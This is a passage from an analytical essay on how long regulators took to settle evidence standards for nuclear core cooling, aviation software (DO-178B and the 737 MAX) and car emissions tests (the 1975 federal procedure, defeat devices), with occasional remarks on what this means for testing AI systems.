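| Oxidation at any one point | No numerical limit | 17% of the cladding's thickness |
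| Reaction across the whole core | 1% of the cladding | Hydrogen equal to 1% of the cladding reacting |
| Shape of the core | Still coolable | Still coolable |
| Long-term cooling | Required | Required |

The first two changes were based on experiments on brittle zirconium. Brittleness depends on time as well as temperature, so a tube may become more brittle after a long spell at a moderate temperature than after a short one at a high temperature. The 17% limit accounts for both. It caps the share of the metal's thickness that would turn to oxide if all the oxygen the tube absorbed went into making oxide.

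The Commission also required applicants to allow for cladding that swells and bursts, which makes the 17% limit much harder to meet. In an example with invented figures, a tube's wall is 0.60 mm thick and steam oxidises 0.06 mm of it from the outside. That is 10% of the wall, so the tube passes. If the tube swells until its circumference is 50% larger, the wall thins to 0.40 mm. If it then bursts, steam at the same temperature also oxidises the inside, bringing the total to 0.12 mm. That is 30% of the thinner wall, so the tube fails.

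### Pessimism in place of data

Appendix K to the rule specified how applicants should do the calculation. The Commission still lacked realistic experiments, so it generally prescribed values on the pessimistic side of the plausible range for quantities it did not know.

Applicants had to assume that the reactor had been running forever at 102% of its licensed power, which the Commission thought would overstate the heat left in the fuel by 5 to 15%. They then had to add 20% to the heat given in the engineering profession's draft standard. Together, these assumptions put the calculated heat roughly 26 to 38% above a realistic figure (1.05 × 1.2 and 1.15 × 1.2). Applicants also had to assume that the most damaging single failure in the emergency cooling equipment had occurred. The Commission believed that its method for the first phase of the accident, while water was rushing out, overstated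 the heat remaining in the fuel by the equivalent of several hundred degrees.

Appendix K dealt with the Semiscale problem more bluntly. About 90% of the emergency water in Semiscale had escaped through the break, and nobody could say what share would get past the steam in a full-sized reactor. For a break in a pipe leading into a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type of reactor, Appendix K required applicants to assume that all the water injected while the steam could still sweep it away was lost, and that the reactor began to refill only afterwards.

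Margins like these can replace knowledge only if someone knows which direction is worse. In a reactor, more heat or less water is worse, but the direction was not always obvious. The main pumps might jam or spin freely after a break, and either could be worse, so Appendix K required applicants to assume a jam if that gave the highest temperature and free spinning if it did not. Whether interim criteria could work for AI depends partly on whether testers can tell which direction is worse for a model.

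The experts also made an error in the unsafe direction. Appendix K listed the Dougall-Rohsenow formula for heat transfer as acceptable, but later research found that under some conditions it overstated how fast heat would leave the cladding, which made the fuel look cooler than it would be. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission removed the formula from the list but let existing users keep it, because the other margins were large enough to cover the error. This is a good argument for using several separate margins, since any one of them may be wrong.

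Because of the rule, manufacturers redesigned fuel assemblies, and one utility closed an old plant rather than pay for the changes. In its *Report on Evaluation Models for Commission Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (November 1974), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found that all four manufacturers had calculation methods that would conform to Appendix K after some further changes. The committee added that a good calculation was not the goal and that it still wanted better cooling systems.

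I date the settled standard to January 1974, nineteen years and four months after the Act.

The manufacturers' methods followed within the year. In 1987 the regulator asked whether to keep Appendix K indefinitely, and 17 of the 21 commenters who addressed the question said yes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021) still listed the core cooling criteria among its licensing standards.

### Nader v. NRC

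The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and his co-petitioners had meanwhile asked the AEC to shut down twenty plants, or cut their power, because nobody had shown that their emergency cooling would work. The AEC refused in 1973, saying that the law required reasonable assurance and that no plant could be free of risk. The case reached the federal appeals court in Washington, which decided it on 30 May 1975, after the final rule had come out.

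Nader's side argued that the AEC's own design criteria demanded "abundant" cooling, and that passing the interim criteria did not prove a plant had it. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the D.C. Circuit held that the AEC had written the interim criteria to define "abundant", so a plant that met them also met the cooling requirement. The court added that if the AEC had to close reactors whenever a witness criticised them, it could never hold a hearing on tougher rules. The court also held it against the petitioners that they had taken no part in the hearing.

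The twenty plants kept running. But the judges were asking whether the AEC had acted arbitrarily, which is a much easier test to pass than showing that the water would reach the core. They relied on the weight of expert opinion and described the advisory committee's support for the criteria as "unqualified", although the committee's letter of January 1972 had said that some provisions might not be conservative.

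By then the AEC had found the interim criteria a little too lax, since it had lowered the temperature limit and added the rules on swelling and oxidation. No large pipe broke at an American plant while they were in force, so nobody learned whether they would have been good enough.

### Realistic calculations

After the hearing the AEC spent much more on safety research. The Idaho laboratory ran the LOFT experiment in the late 1970s and 1980s, testing emergency cooling under various pipe breaks in a working reactor. These tests should have informed the rule, but they came after it was adopted.

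By 1988 this and other research had convinced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that cladding in a real accident would stay much cooler than Appendix K calculations suggested. In the Federal Register (1988) of 16 September, the Commission allowed applicants either to keep using Appendix K or to calculate realistically. Those who calculated realistically had to estimate the uncertainty in the result and show a high probability of staying within the limits. The Commission regarded 95 percent as high enough.

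Suppose a realistic calculation gives a peak temperature of 1,500°F, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200°F. The 95th percentile is

1,500 + 1.645 × 200 = 1,829°F,

well under 2,200°F. If the standard deviation were 450°F, the same plant would come out at 2,240°F and fail. (These figures are invented.) Under this method a company gains room to run its reactor harder by learning more, because better experiments shrink the uncertainty. Under Appendix K most of the margins were fixed, whatever anyone learned.

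One commenter objected that the Commission was acting only to save money, and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The Commission replied that the margins had "served the public well in 1974", when uncertainty was great, but that keeping them now would waste resources better spent on safety elsewhere. The same commenter pointed out that full-scale tests of the problem found at Semiscale were still unfinished seventeen years later. The Commission had results from one full-scale test, which showed more margin than the small tests had suggested, and it did not wait for the rest. No one had yet fully demonstrated the Commission's own method for estimating uncertainty, although reviewers thought it promising.

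The major correction came in 1988, just over thirty-four years after the Act. Unlike the correction in the Vioxx case, it loosened the standard, which had been too cautious.

Someone more interested in errors that cause harm could choose 1979, nearly twenty-five years after the Act. That March, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The 1974 rule defined a loss-of-coolant accident as a break in a pipe, and participants in the hearing had not been allowed to dwell on how accidents start. After the accident, the Commission kept the rule's limits of 2,200°F and 17%, but it paid far more attention to operators and pressed manufacturers to model small leaks realistically, because these were more likely than the huge break that had dominated the argument.

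Three Mile Island also drew attention to a second standard of evidence, which took longer to establish. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 tried to estimate how often serious accidents would happen, the question that the AEC had ruled out of its hearing. It used probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the ways an accident could begin and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that each safeguard then fails. If a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, that sequence melts a core about once in a million years. The multiplication is valid only if each probability accounts for the failures before it, since a fire or a careless crew can disable several safeguards at once. Serious accidents are also too rare for anyone to check the estimates directly. The Commission brought these estimates into its rules bit by bit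 after 1979, so no single year marks their acceptance. In 1988 it defended its new rule with similar reasoning, arguing that a large pipe break was so unlikely that the choice of calculation made little difference to public risk.

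## Aviation software: from a general safety rule to DO-178B

American nuclear regulators defended their 1988 cooling rule partly by arguing that a large pipe break was very unlikely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had already made arguments of that kind compulsory. On 8 April 1970 it published a revised rule on the systems of large airliners, section 25.1309 of its regulations. The old version had concentrated on single faults, and the new one made manufacturers consider combinations of faults as well. It also tied the tolerable probability of a failure to its consequences, so a failure that would stop the aircraft from flying on and landing safely had to be "extremely improbable".

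The rule covered an aircraft's equipment and systems in general and did not mention software, because airliners then had very little of it. It still applied when manufacturers later used computers to run engines and flight controls. The 1970 criteria stayed in force until the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised them. The mandate for flight software therefore dates from 1970, but for part of the lag that followed, hardly anyone needed an accepted test for software.

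### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) defined "extremely improbable" as a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less, normally per hour of flight. It is an advisory circular, a document that explains how a company can satisfy a regulation.

Two rough calculations lead to this figure, as Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains. The first starts from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which comes to about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 dangerous failures to prevent. For none of them to be expected in the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of about

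1 ÷ (10,000,000 × 100) = 1 in a billion per hour.

The second calculation starts from the accident record. Airliners of the generation before computers had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. The calculation divides the resulting rate, one system-related accident per 10 million hours, among the same 100 dangerous failures.

Both calculations rely on a guess that there are 100 such failures. The first also assumes a small fleet, while a modern type can have thousands of aircraft. If 5,000 aircraft each flew the same hours, and all 100 failures were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about 50 catastrophes in its lifetime, compared with one in the original fleet. Real fleets have far fewer, so most of their systems must be well inside the limit. Regulators kept the numerical limit and describe it as an aid to engineering judgement.

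Engineers can work with such a number for hardware. Service records show how often a type of pump or relay fails, and an analyst can multiply those rates much as in a nuclear risk assessment. The FAA complained in 1982 that the most common error in the calculations it received was mishandling failures that were not independent.

Software fails when some combination of inputs triggers an error already in the program, not because it wears out, and every copy of the program has the same error. Engineers have no table of failure rates to look up, and a second computer running the same program gives no protection against these errors. The FAA admitted in the 1982 circular that neither it nor the industry had found a valid way to calculate their probability.

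### Three billion hours

The obvious alternative is to run the software and count its failures. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below one in a billion, a tester needs a run so long that a program failing at exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting through it:

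e^(−T ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 billion hours.

That is about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would need about 340 years, and if the program failed on any of them, the engineers would have to correct it and start again. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match real flying. The same arithmetic limits what a drug trial can show about rare harms, and whether testing alone can show that an AI system almost never misbehaves.

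In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA rejected two apparent shortcuts. The first is to plot how the time between failures lengthens as programmers remove errors, and then extend the curve. They found that these reliability growth models still need far too much testing.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program. If two versions failed independently, each once in 100,000 hours, they would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. Testing each version would take about 300,000 hours, which 100 computers could finish in four months. But different programmers often make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem. To show that the versions fail independently, a tester would have to observe how often they fail together, which would again take billions of hours.

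Prior beliefs do not help much either. Suppose a tester begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the probability that the program will survive another t hours is T ÷ (T + t). A program that has passed 10,000 hours of tests therefore has an even chance of lasting another 10,000, and about 1 chance in 1,000 of lasting the 10 million hours that the original fleet would fly. Only strong evidence from another source can close that gap. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites what Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, wrote in 1993 about the limits of what anyone can establish for software that must be extremely dependable.

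### Checking how the code was made

By then the FAA had been accepting other evidence for eleven years. In the 1982 circular, it told manufacturers to follow a document called DO-178 for any software whose failure would affect safety. The Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, now RTCA, published DO-178 that year. RTCA is a private body in which manufacturers, regulators and other interested parties write standards together. Work on DO-178 began in the late 1970s, according to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*.

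This was the first usable test, and it came twelve years and five months after the mandate. The FAA called its circular an acceptable means of compliance "but not the only means", so applicants could in theory ignore it. But a company that rejected DO-178 had to persuade the FAA to accept a different method, and had to raise the matter early in its programme.

RTCA replaced DO-178 with DO-178A on 22 March 1985. The FAA was blunter than before in *System Design and Analysis* (1988), writing that it was "not feasible" to assess how many errors remained in finished software. It also told engineers to ignore software complexity when judging how complex a system was, because DO-178A dealt with software separately.

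DO-178B, dated 1 December 1992, was the version that lasted. It sorts software into five levels by the worst that could happen if the software failed, and gives each level a list of objectives.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot fly on and land safely | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: the crew may be unable to do their job properly | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
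| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or inconvenience | More than 1 in 100,000 | 28 |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | None |

The probabilities in the table come from the rule on aircraft systems, and the objectives come from DO-178B. The objectives cover plans, written requirements, reviews, tests and careful records of every version. The developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For some objectives, people outside the development team must do the checking. DO-178B lets the company choose its programming methods.

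Testing is still a large part of the work, but testers check whether the code meets its requirements rather than measure a failure rate. They also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. Level A software has to meet a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires testers to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose a program should open the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. A single test with both conditions true would run the instruction but would not reveal whether the program ignored the wheels. The criterion requires three tests, one with both conditions true and two with a different condition false in each. For a decision with ten conditions, it requires at least 11 tests, out of 1,024 possible combinations.

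The testers must derive these tests from the requirements and then see which parts of the code the tests reach. If the tests never reach some code, either a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there. Rushby calls finding these two problems further purposes of the criterion, beyond thorough testing. DO-178B does not state any of these purposes. A company proposing a new method has to show that it meets the "intent" of an objective, and may satisfy the obvious intent while missing another.

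DO-178B is the best candidate for the settled standard, which puts the lag from the general safety rule at twenty-two years and almost eight months. The industry still worked from DO-178B nearly two decades after its publication, and its successor amended it but kept its approach.

### What the checks are worth

DO-178B supplies evidence about how people built and checked the software, while the 1970 rule concerns the probability of a disaster. Rushby points out that nobody had explained how the process leads to the required probability. Between Level B and Level A, the tolerable probability falls by a factor of 100, but DO-178B adds only one objective.

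Littlewood and others proposed a way to connect them, which Rushby develops. He calls a program perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Reviews and tests can't prove that a program is perfect, but they can make it more likely. In simplified form,

P(failure) ≤ P(the program is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect).

A perfect program never fails, so only the imperfect case contributes to the probability of failure. Nuclear regulators assume that the software in a reactor's protection system is imperfect, which sets the first term at 1, and require enough random testing to show that the second is below about 1 in 1,000. This testing is feasible because such a system acts only in an emergency, and about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would be enough. Aviation regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely entirely on the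 process to make imperfection unlikely.

Taken literally, that would mean at most one Level A program in a billion has a dangerous flaw, which Rushby doubts. By 2011 several incidents had involved software, and the programs concerned had flown far fewer than a billion hours, so he estimated an overall failure rate of around 1 in 10 million hours or worse, about a hundred times the nominal target. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft heavily, although they claim no credit for that under DO-178B. If those tests bring the second term down to 1 in 1,000, the process needs to account for only about 1 in 10,000. His numbers are rough, and he says he is "cutting a lot of corners".

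The industry could instead have used safety cases, in which a company writes its own argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe. A safety case makes the link between evidence and conclusion explicit, and a company can fit it to an unusual design. But its quality depends on the people who write and review it. After a British military Nimrod aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review judged its safety case worthless. DO-178B gives regulators an accumulated body of practice and a fixed minimum, but nobody wrote down the argument linking the evidence it requires to safety.

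### The safety record

Rushby reported in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. Software had also prevented many crashes. Half of all aviation deaths had once come from disoriented pilots flying working aircraft into the ground. Warning systems that depend on software have largely ended such accidents, at least among airlines that operate to North American and Western European standards.

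The record is good evidence that the whole system works, but weaker evidence for DO-178B in particular, because even a poor standard might have looked good in this industry. Investigators examine every accident and serious incident, and the lessons go into later standards. Few companies build flight systems, most of them have done it for decades, and new generations of aircraft arrive only every ten or twenty years.

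The FAA's supervision complicates the question further because it relies on engineers whom the agency approves but manufacturers employ. These engineers know the products better than an outside inspector would, but they are also checking their own employer's work. Rushby worried that manufacturers were handing more software to distant subcontractors, who had less experience building safe aircraft and used outside consultants to do this checking.

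In one of the serious incidents, false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched caused the slats, the movable panels at the front of the wing that help an aircraft fly slowly, to retract during take-off. Separate systems had interacted in a way that nobody expected. Because of such interactions, the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, but Rushby doubted that reviewers could still follow all the interactions in a modern aircraft.

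He also found that essentially all the known failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. The engineers who assess the safety of a whole aircraft write requirements for its systems, others turn these into requirements for software, and programmers then write the code. DO-178B checks the last step most thoroughly. It requires evidence that the software requirements agree with the system requirements, but it can't establish that the system requirements were right.

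### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had given the aircraft a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

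The software met its requirements. Boeing had required it to act on one sensor and to act repeatedly. Boeing's safety assessment had rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic because the company assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter the problem.

Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, designers had to assume that any single part might fail during a flight, however unlikely that was, and ensure that the aircraft could still land safely, so one faulty sensor should never have been enough to cause a crash. But in the same guidance the FAA let manufacturers take full credit for reasonable crew responses, and said that nobody could usefully estimate the probability of crew error. Once Boeing had assumed that pilots would cope, it no longer had to classify the failure of a single sensor as catastrophic. The safety of the design then depended on a judgement about how surprised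 people behave in a noisy cockpit, and none of DO-178B's 66 objectives tests that judgement.

A higher software level would not have helped much either, because it would have added checks that the code met its requirements, and the code already met them. When the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required changes to the function itself. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts once for each event, and cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can pull it up.

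The claim about the safety record has survived these accidents, in a narrow sense. Levy and Perl repeated it in 2026, writing that there are no recorded commercial crashes attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. That can be true because the claim leaves out errors in the requirements, where Rushby had found nearly all the failures. The record since 1992 is strong evidence that programmers wrote correct code, but it is much less reassuring about whether the software could fly an aircraft into the sea, because that also depends on the requirements.

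### DO-178C and the date of the correction

RTCA approved the next version, DO-178C, on 13 December 2011, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). That was forty-one years and eight months after the mandate. Work had begun in March 2005, mainly because programming had changed. Some companies wanted to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has a given property, but much of DO-178B explicitly called for tests. DO-178C came with supplements on formal methods and other newer techniques. DO-178C still gave no guidance on predicting reliability from data about a program's development, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The industry is now preparing a separate standard for machine learning, due in December 2026 according to Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026).

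Of the available dates, 2011 is the most natural for a major correction to the software standard, but it fits the definition poorly because much of DO-178C clarified or extended the old text. One change did address the weak point Rushby had identified, by adding more exchange of information between the aircraft's systems and software engineers. Seven years later, that exchange did not stop Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilots, which came from the safety assessment.

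If only corrections that follow a deadly error count, the relevant one is the redesign of MCAS in 2020, fifty years after the mandate. The FAA changed the 1970 rule itself in August 2024, after concluding that the rule did not stop it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with a second one and cause a catastrophe. An advisory group had recommended a consistent set of requirements in May 2010, and European regulators adopted them in January 2020, more than four years before the FAA did.

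## Car emissions: from the 1970 Clean Air Act to a test that matched real driving

Aviation regulators wanted proof that flight software would almost never fail, which nobody could measure directly. Car exhaust is much easier to measure, because a laboratory can collect it from the tailpipe and calculate the weight of each pollutant. When Congress ordered far cleaner cars at the end of 1970, officials published a test in under six months, but they took another 25 years to make it resemble the way people drive.

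Federal exhaust limits existed before the 1970 Clean Air Act. A 1965 law let the government set technically feasible limits, and the first ones applied to 1968 models. Progress was slow, and in 1967 the cabinet secretary responsible told senators that the state of the art "has tended to meander along" until regulation moved it forward. Two years later the Justice Department sued the four largest car makers for conspiring to delay emission controls. The case was settled.

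The Clean Air Amendments of 31 December 1970 required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, write that Congress deliberately set standards that existing technology could not meet. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor, called the 1975 standards "drastic medicine". The mandate dates from this Act because the 1965 law required only what car makers could already do.

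### A driving cycle from Los Angeles

Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 180 days to publish the limits and the method of measuring them. The agency issued both on 23 June 1971, six days before the deadline. The method was the first usable test, and it came less than six months after the mandate.

The EPA could move quickly because engineers had been studying the problem for years, mostly in Los Angeles. California had limited exhaust emissions starting with 1966 models, two years before the federal government. The *Los Angeles traffic pattern survey* had continuously recorded drivers' speeds, along with engine readings that could be used to calculate emissions. In *Laboratory Simulation of Driving Conditions in the Los Angeles Area*, Hass, Sweeney and Pattison (1966) used one car to lay out a street route that resembled morning commutes, then devised a laboratory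 driving cycle and checked it against the route with seven cars of different sizes. Congress seems to have known that much of this work was done, since the 180-day deadline applied to measurement techniques only "if not promulgated prior to" the Act.

The federal test for 1970 cars was the 7-mode test, a short fixed sequence of idling, speeding up, cruising and slowing down that the driver repeated several times. The EPA replaced it with a test based on an actual drive. *Development of the Federal Urban Driving Schedule* (Kruse and Huls, 1973) describes how engineers recorded speeds along a 12-mile Los Angeles route called LA4, chose a typical run, and shortened it to 7.5 miles while preserving features such as average speed, idling time and number of stops. The resulting schedule lasts 1,372 seconds and averages 19.6 mph, with 18 periods of driving separated by idling.

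Technicians let the car stand until its engine is cold, then put its drive wheels on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that resist the wheels roughly as air and tyre drag would on a road. A driver follows the speed trace second by second while equipment mixes the exhaust with air and collects a sample of the mixture in a bag. Technicians calculate the grams of a pollutant from its concentration in the bag and the total amount of mixture that passed through the equipment, then divide by the miles driven.

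### Converting the old limits

Changing the test created a legal difficulty. Congress had required a 90% cut from the 1970 limits, which were 2.2 grams of hydrocarbons and 23 grams of carbon monoxide per mile on the 7-mode test. The same car would emit a different amount on the new test, so the EPA needed to convert the old limits to their equivalents on the new test.

*Evolution of Federal Light-Duty Mass Emission Regulations* (Huls, 1973) reports that engineers ran 138 cars of the 1970 model year through both the 7-mode test and its 1972 replacement, and another 90 cars through both the 1972 test and the version planned for 1975. From the average ratios between the tests' results, they calculated that the 1970 limits were equivalent to 4.1 grams of hydrocarbons and 34 grams of carbon monoxide per mile on the 1975 test. The limits for 1975 cars were a tenth of these figures, 0.41 and 3.4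 grams per mile.

If officials had taken a tenth of the old numbers, the limits would have been 0.22 and 2.3, about half and two-thirds of the actual limits. Measurements of the 228 cars in these two programmes therefore affected the strictness of the law as much as some of the arguments in Congress did. Converting the numbers was clearly fairer than ignoring the change of test. But the ratios were averages for cars of that period, and a car that was unusually dirty when cold could do much worse on the new test than its old result suggested.

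### The first eight minutes

The 1972 test measured a single trip from a cold start. An engine pollutes most when it is cold, and a catalytic converter, which most manufacturers later used to clean the exhaust, hardly works until it is hot. But many drivers restart a car that is still warm. For 1975 the EPA added a third phase, in which the driver switches off the engine for ten minutes and then repeats the first 505 seconds of the test.

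Let C be the grams of a pollutant from the first 505 seconds after a cold start, S the grams from the rest of the trip, and H the grams from the repeated 505 seconds after a warm start. The formula in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculations; exhaust emissions* (2011) then amounts to

grams per mile = 0.43 × (C + S) ÷ 7.5 + 0.57 × (H + S) ÷ 7.5.

The weights treat 43% of trips as starting cold and 57% as starting warm.

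Suppose a car emits 4.5 grams of hydrocarbons in C, 0.3 in S and 0.9 in H (invented figures). The cold trip comes to 4.8 ÷ 7.5 = 0.64 grams per mile and the warm trip to 1.2 ÷ 7.5 = 0.16, so the result is

0.43 × 0.64 + 0.57 × 0.16 = 0.37.

The car meets the limit of 0.41, but it would have scored 0.64 on the 1972 test. Halving C would lower the 1975 result to 0.24, while halving H would lower it only to 0.33, so an engineer with a fixed budget would work on the first eight minutes after a cold start.

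### Predicting that the cars would pass

The companies' first big court case under the Act was about whether they could pass the test by 1975. The law let the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a company showed, among other things, that effective technology was not available. Volvo, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester applied for the suspension in the spring of 1972. The EPA had sixty days to decide.

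The EPA had data on 500 test cars. Only one, Chrysler's car 333, had met both limits, and only if the agency left out some high readings that it blamed on engine malfunctions. No car had met them after 50,000 miles, the distance over which the law required cars to comply. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused the suspensions on 12 May 1972 because he predicted that the companies could meet the limits in time.

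His staff based the prediction on the formula that the EPA planned to use for approving 1975 cars:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

EPA staff put the factor for Ford's cars at 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, so the cars would supposedly become cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question independently, used 2.5. In one test, the EPA measured car 333 at 0.29 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. Multiplying that by the agency's factor of 0.73 for that car gives a forecast of 0.21 grams, well inside the limit. Multiplying it by the Academy's 2.5 gives 0.73 grams, and the car would fail.

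General Motors had tested few cars with the type of catalyst that the EPA thought best, so the agency took the untreated exhaust of a General Motors engine and assumed that a catalyst tested mostly on Fords would clean it equally well. Its forecast that the industry could comply depended on one Ford, one Chrysler and this hypothetical General Motors car. The agency gave no margin of error, although the Academy had put the error in the manufacturers' data alone at 20 to 30% either way.

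In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, decided on 10 February 1973, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the EPA could rely on forecasts rather than wait for finished cars. But the companies had produced the only actual measurements, and to outweigh them the agency had to give a reasoned account of why its method was reliable. The court wrote that "one must distinguish between prediction and prophecy" and sent the case back.

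The judges also disagreed with the EPA about which mistake would be worse. George Allen, an agency official, had argued that if the EPA wrongly refused a suspension it could relax the limits later, but if it wrongly granted one it could do little. The court thought a late relaxation would hurt Ford, which was ahead of General Motors. Ford would have equipped its factories to build cleaner cars that drove less well, and would then have to sell them against General Motors cars that met a weaker limit. The Academy had estimated that a year's delay would add little pollution, because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than older ones. So the court put the burden of justifying the forecast on the EPA.

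Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but did not think judges should assess "dynamometer extrapolations". He wanted the EPA to let companies challenge its methods at a hearing before it decided, so that other experts would find the mistakes. The sixty-day limit had left almost no time for that.

### Postponed limits and a settled test

On 11 April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the suspension and set interim limits. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) prints his reasons. He feared that fitting catalysts to every model in the same year would cause shortages and defects. His interim limits would therefore require catalysts on cars sold in California, about a tenth of the national market, so that each company would gain experience before the rest of the country followed.

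The table gives limits in grams per mile on the 1975 test.

| Cars | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1970 Act's targets for 1975–76 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1975 models, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 1975 models, other states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1981 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The EPA granted more postponements, as did Congress, which rewrote the timetable in 1977. The hydrocarbon target took effect five years late, in 1980. The carbon monoxide target took effect six years late, and about a third of petrol cars had waivers from it in the first two years. The nitrogen oxide limit did not fall to 0.4 grams until the 1994 models.

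The companies' forecasts were poor too. In 1973 General Motors called catalysts on its 1975 cars out of the question, according to a *Science* article that Muskie (1975) put into the Congressional Record in *Clean Air Act*. By March 1975 it was fitting them to 85% of its cars and was pleased with them, because engineers could tune an engine for fuel economy and leave the catalyst to clean up the exhaust. This does not prove that Ruckelshaus was right in 1972, because the catalysts had met interim limits several times looser than the ones he had refused to suspend.

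The test itself was hardly in question during these delays. By April 1973 the EPA, Ford and California all stated their rival proposals in grams per mile on the 1975 procedure, although General Motors wanted easier approval rules. The procedure then became the basis for approving 1975 models. The name "1975 Federal Test Procedure" still appears in a federal regulation reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2022). The settled standard therefore dates from 1975, about four years after the mandate.

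### What the rollers left out

The EPA based its emissions test on a 1960s drive through Los Angeles, and people elsewhere or in later years did not always drive that way. The test's top speed is 56.7 mph, according to DieselNet's *FTP-75*. American motorists often drove faster and accelerated harder, and a 1990 California study found much higher emissions, especially of carbon monoxide, during hard acceleration.

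The EPA suggested in its *Proposed Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1995) that the likely reason was that manufacturers had not adjusted their engines to control pollution under loads that never occurred in the test. A company could do this without intending to cheat, because its engineers had to meet a limit under the test conditions and had little reason to spend money on controlling pollution under any others.

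The EPA listed other differences from the road:

- The car's air conditioner stayed off. Technicians raised the rollers' resistance a little instead, by an amount that shrank at low speeds, where a real air conditioner matters most compared with the other loads on the engine.
- The rollers were small and arranged in pairs, so they pinched and heated the tyres in a way that no road does.
- The simulated load allowed for 300 pounds of passengers and cargo, and the simulated road had no hills.

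In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress gave the EPA eighteen months to review its tests and revise them to reflect "the actual current driving conditions under which motor vehicles are used". The EPA's review team found the existing information on driving plainly inadequate. Nineteen years after adopting the test, the agency still did not know how often Americans accelerated hard. The EPA, the car makers and California's regulators had to collect new data on real trips, and the revision took nearly six years.

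The EPA's *Final Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1996), published on 22 October, kept the 1975 procedure and added two tests. In US06, the driver goes faster and accelerates harder. In SC03, the car starts after a ten-minute stop and runs with its air conditioner on. For cars and lighter trucks, manufacturers had to apply the new tests to 40% of their 2000 models, 80% of their 2001 models and all models from 2002. The EPA wanted to extend the existing level of control to more kinds of driving, not to tighten the limits, but it still expected carbon monoxide emissions from cars and light trucks to fall by 11% and nitrogen oxides by 9%.

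This was the major correction, and it came twenty-five years and almost ten months after the mandate. The first cars had to pass the new tests more than three years after that.

### Defeat devices and Volkswagen

The 1996 tests were still fixed routines on rollers, so a manufacturer could design a car to pollute less during them than elsewhere. American rules banned this by prohibiting defeat devices, meaning any part or software that makes the pollution controls less effective in normal driving than in the test. In its 1995 proposal, the EPA asked whether car computers had become so sophisticated that the ban needed new wording. One alternative was to require a proportionate level of control in all conditions, including those the tests did not cover.

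The agency already had reason to worry because of General Motors, which agreed in November 1995 to a settlement worth about $45 million over some 470,000 Cadillacs. The cars' engine computers added extra fuel whenever the driver switched on the air conditioning, which raised carbon monoxide emissions to as much as three times the limit. This did not show up in the test, which was run with the air conditioning off.

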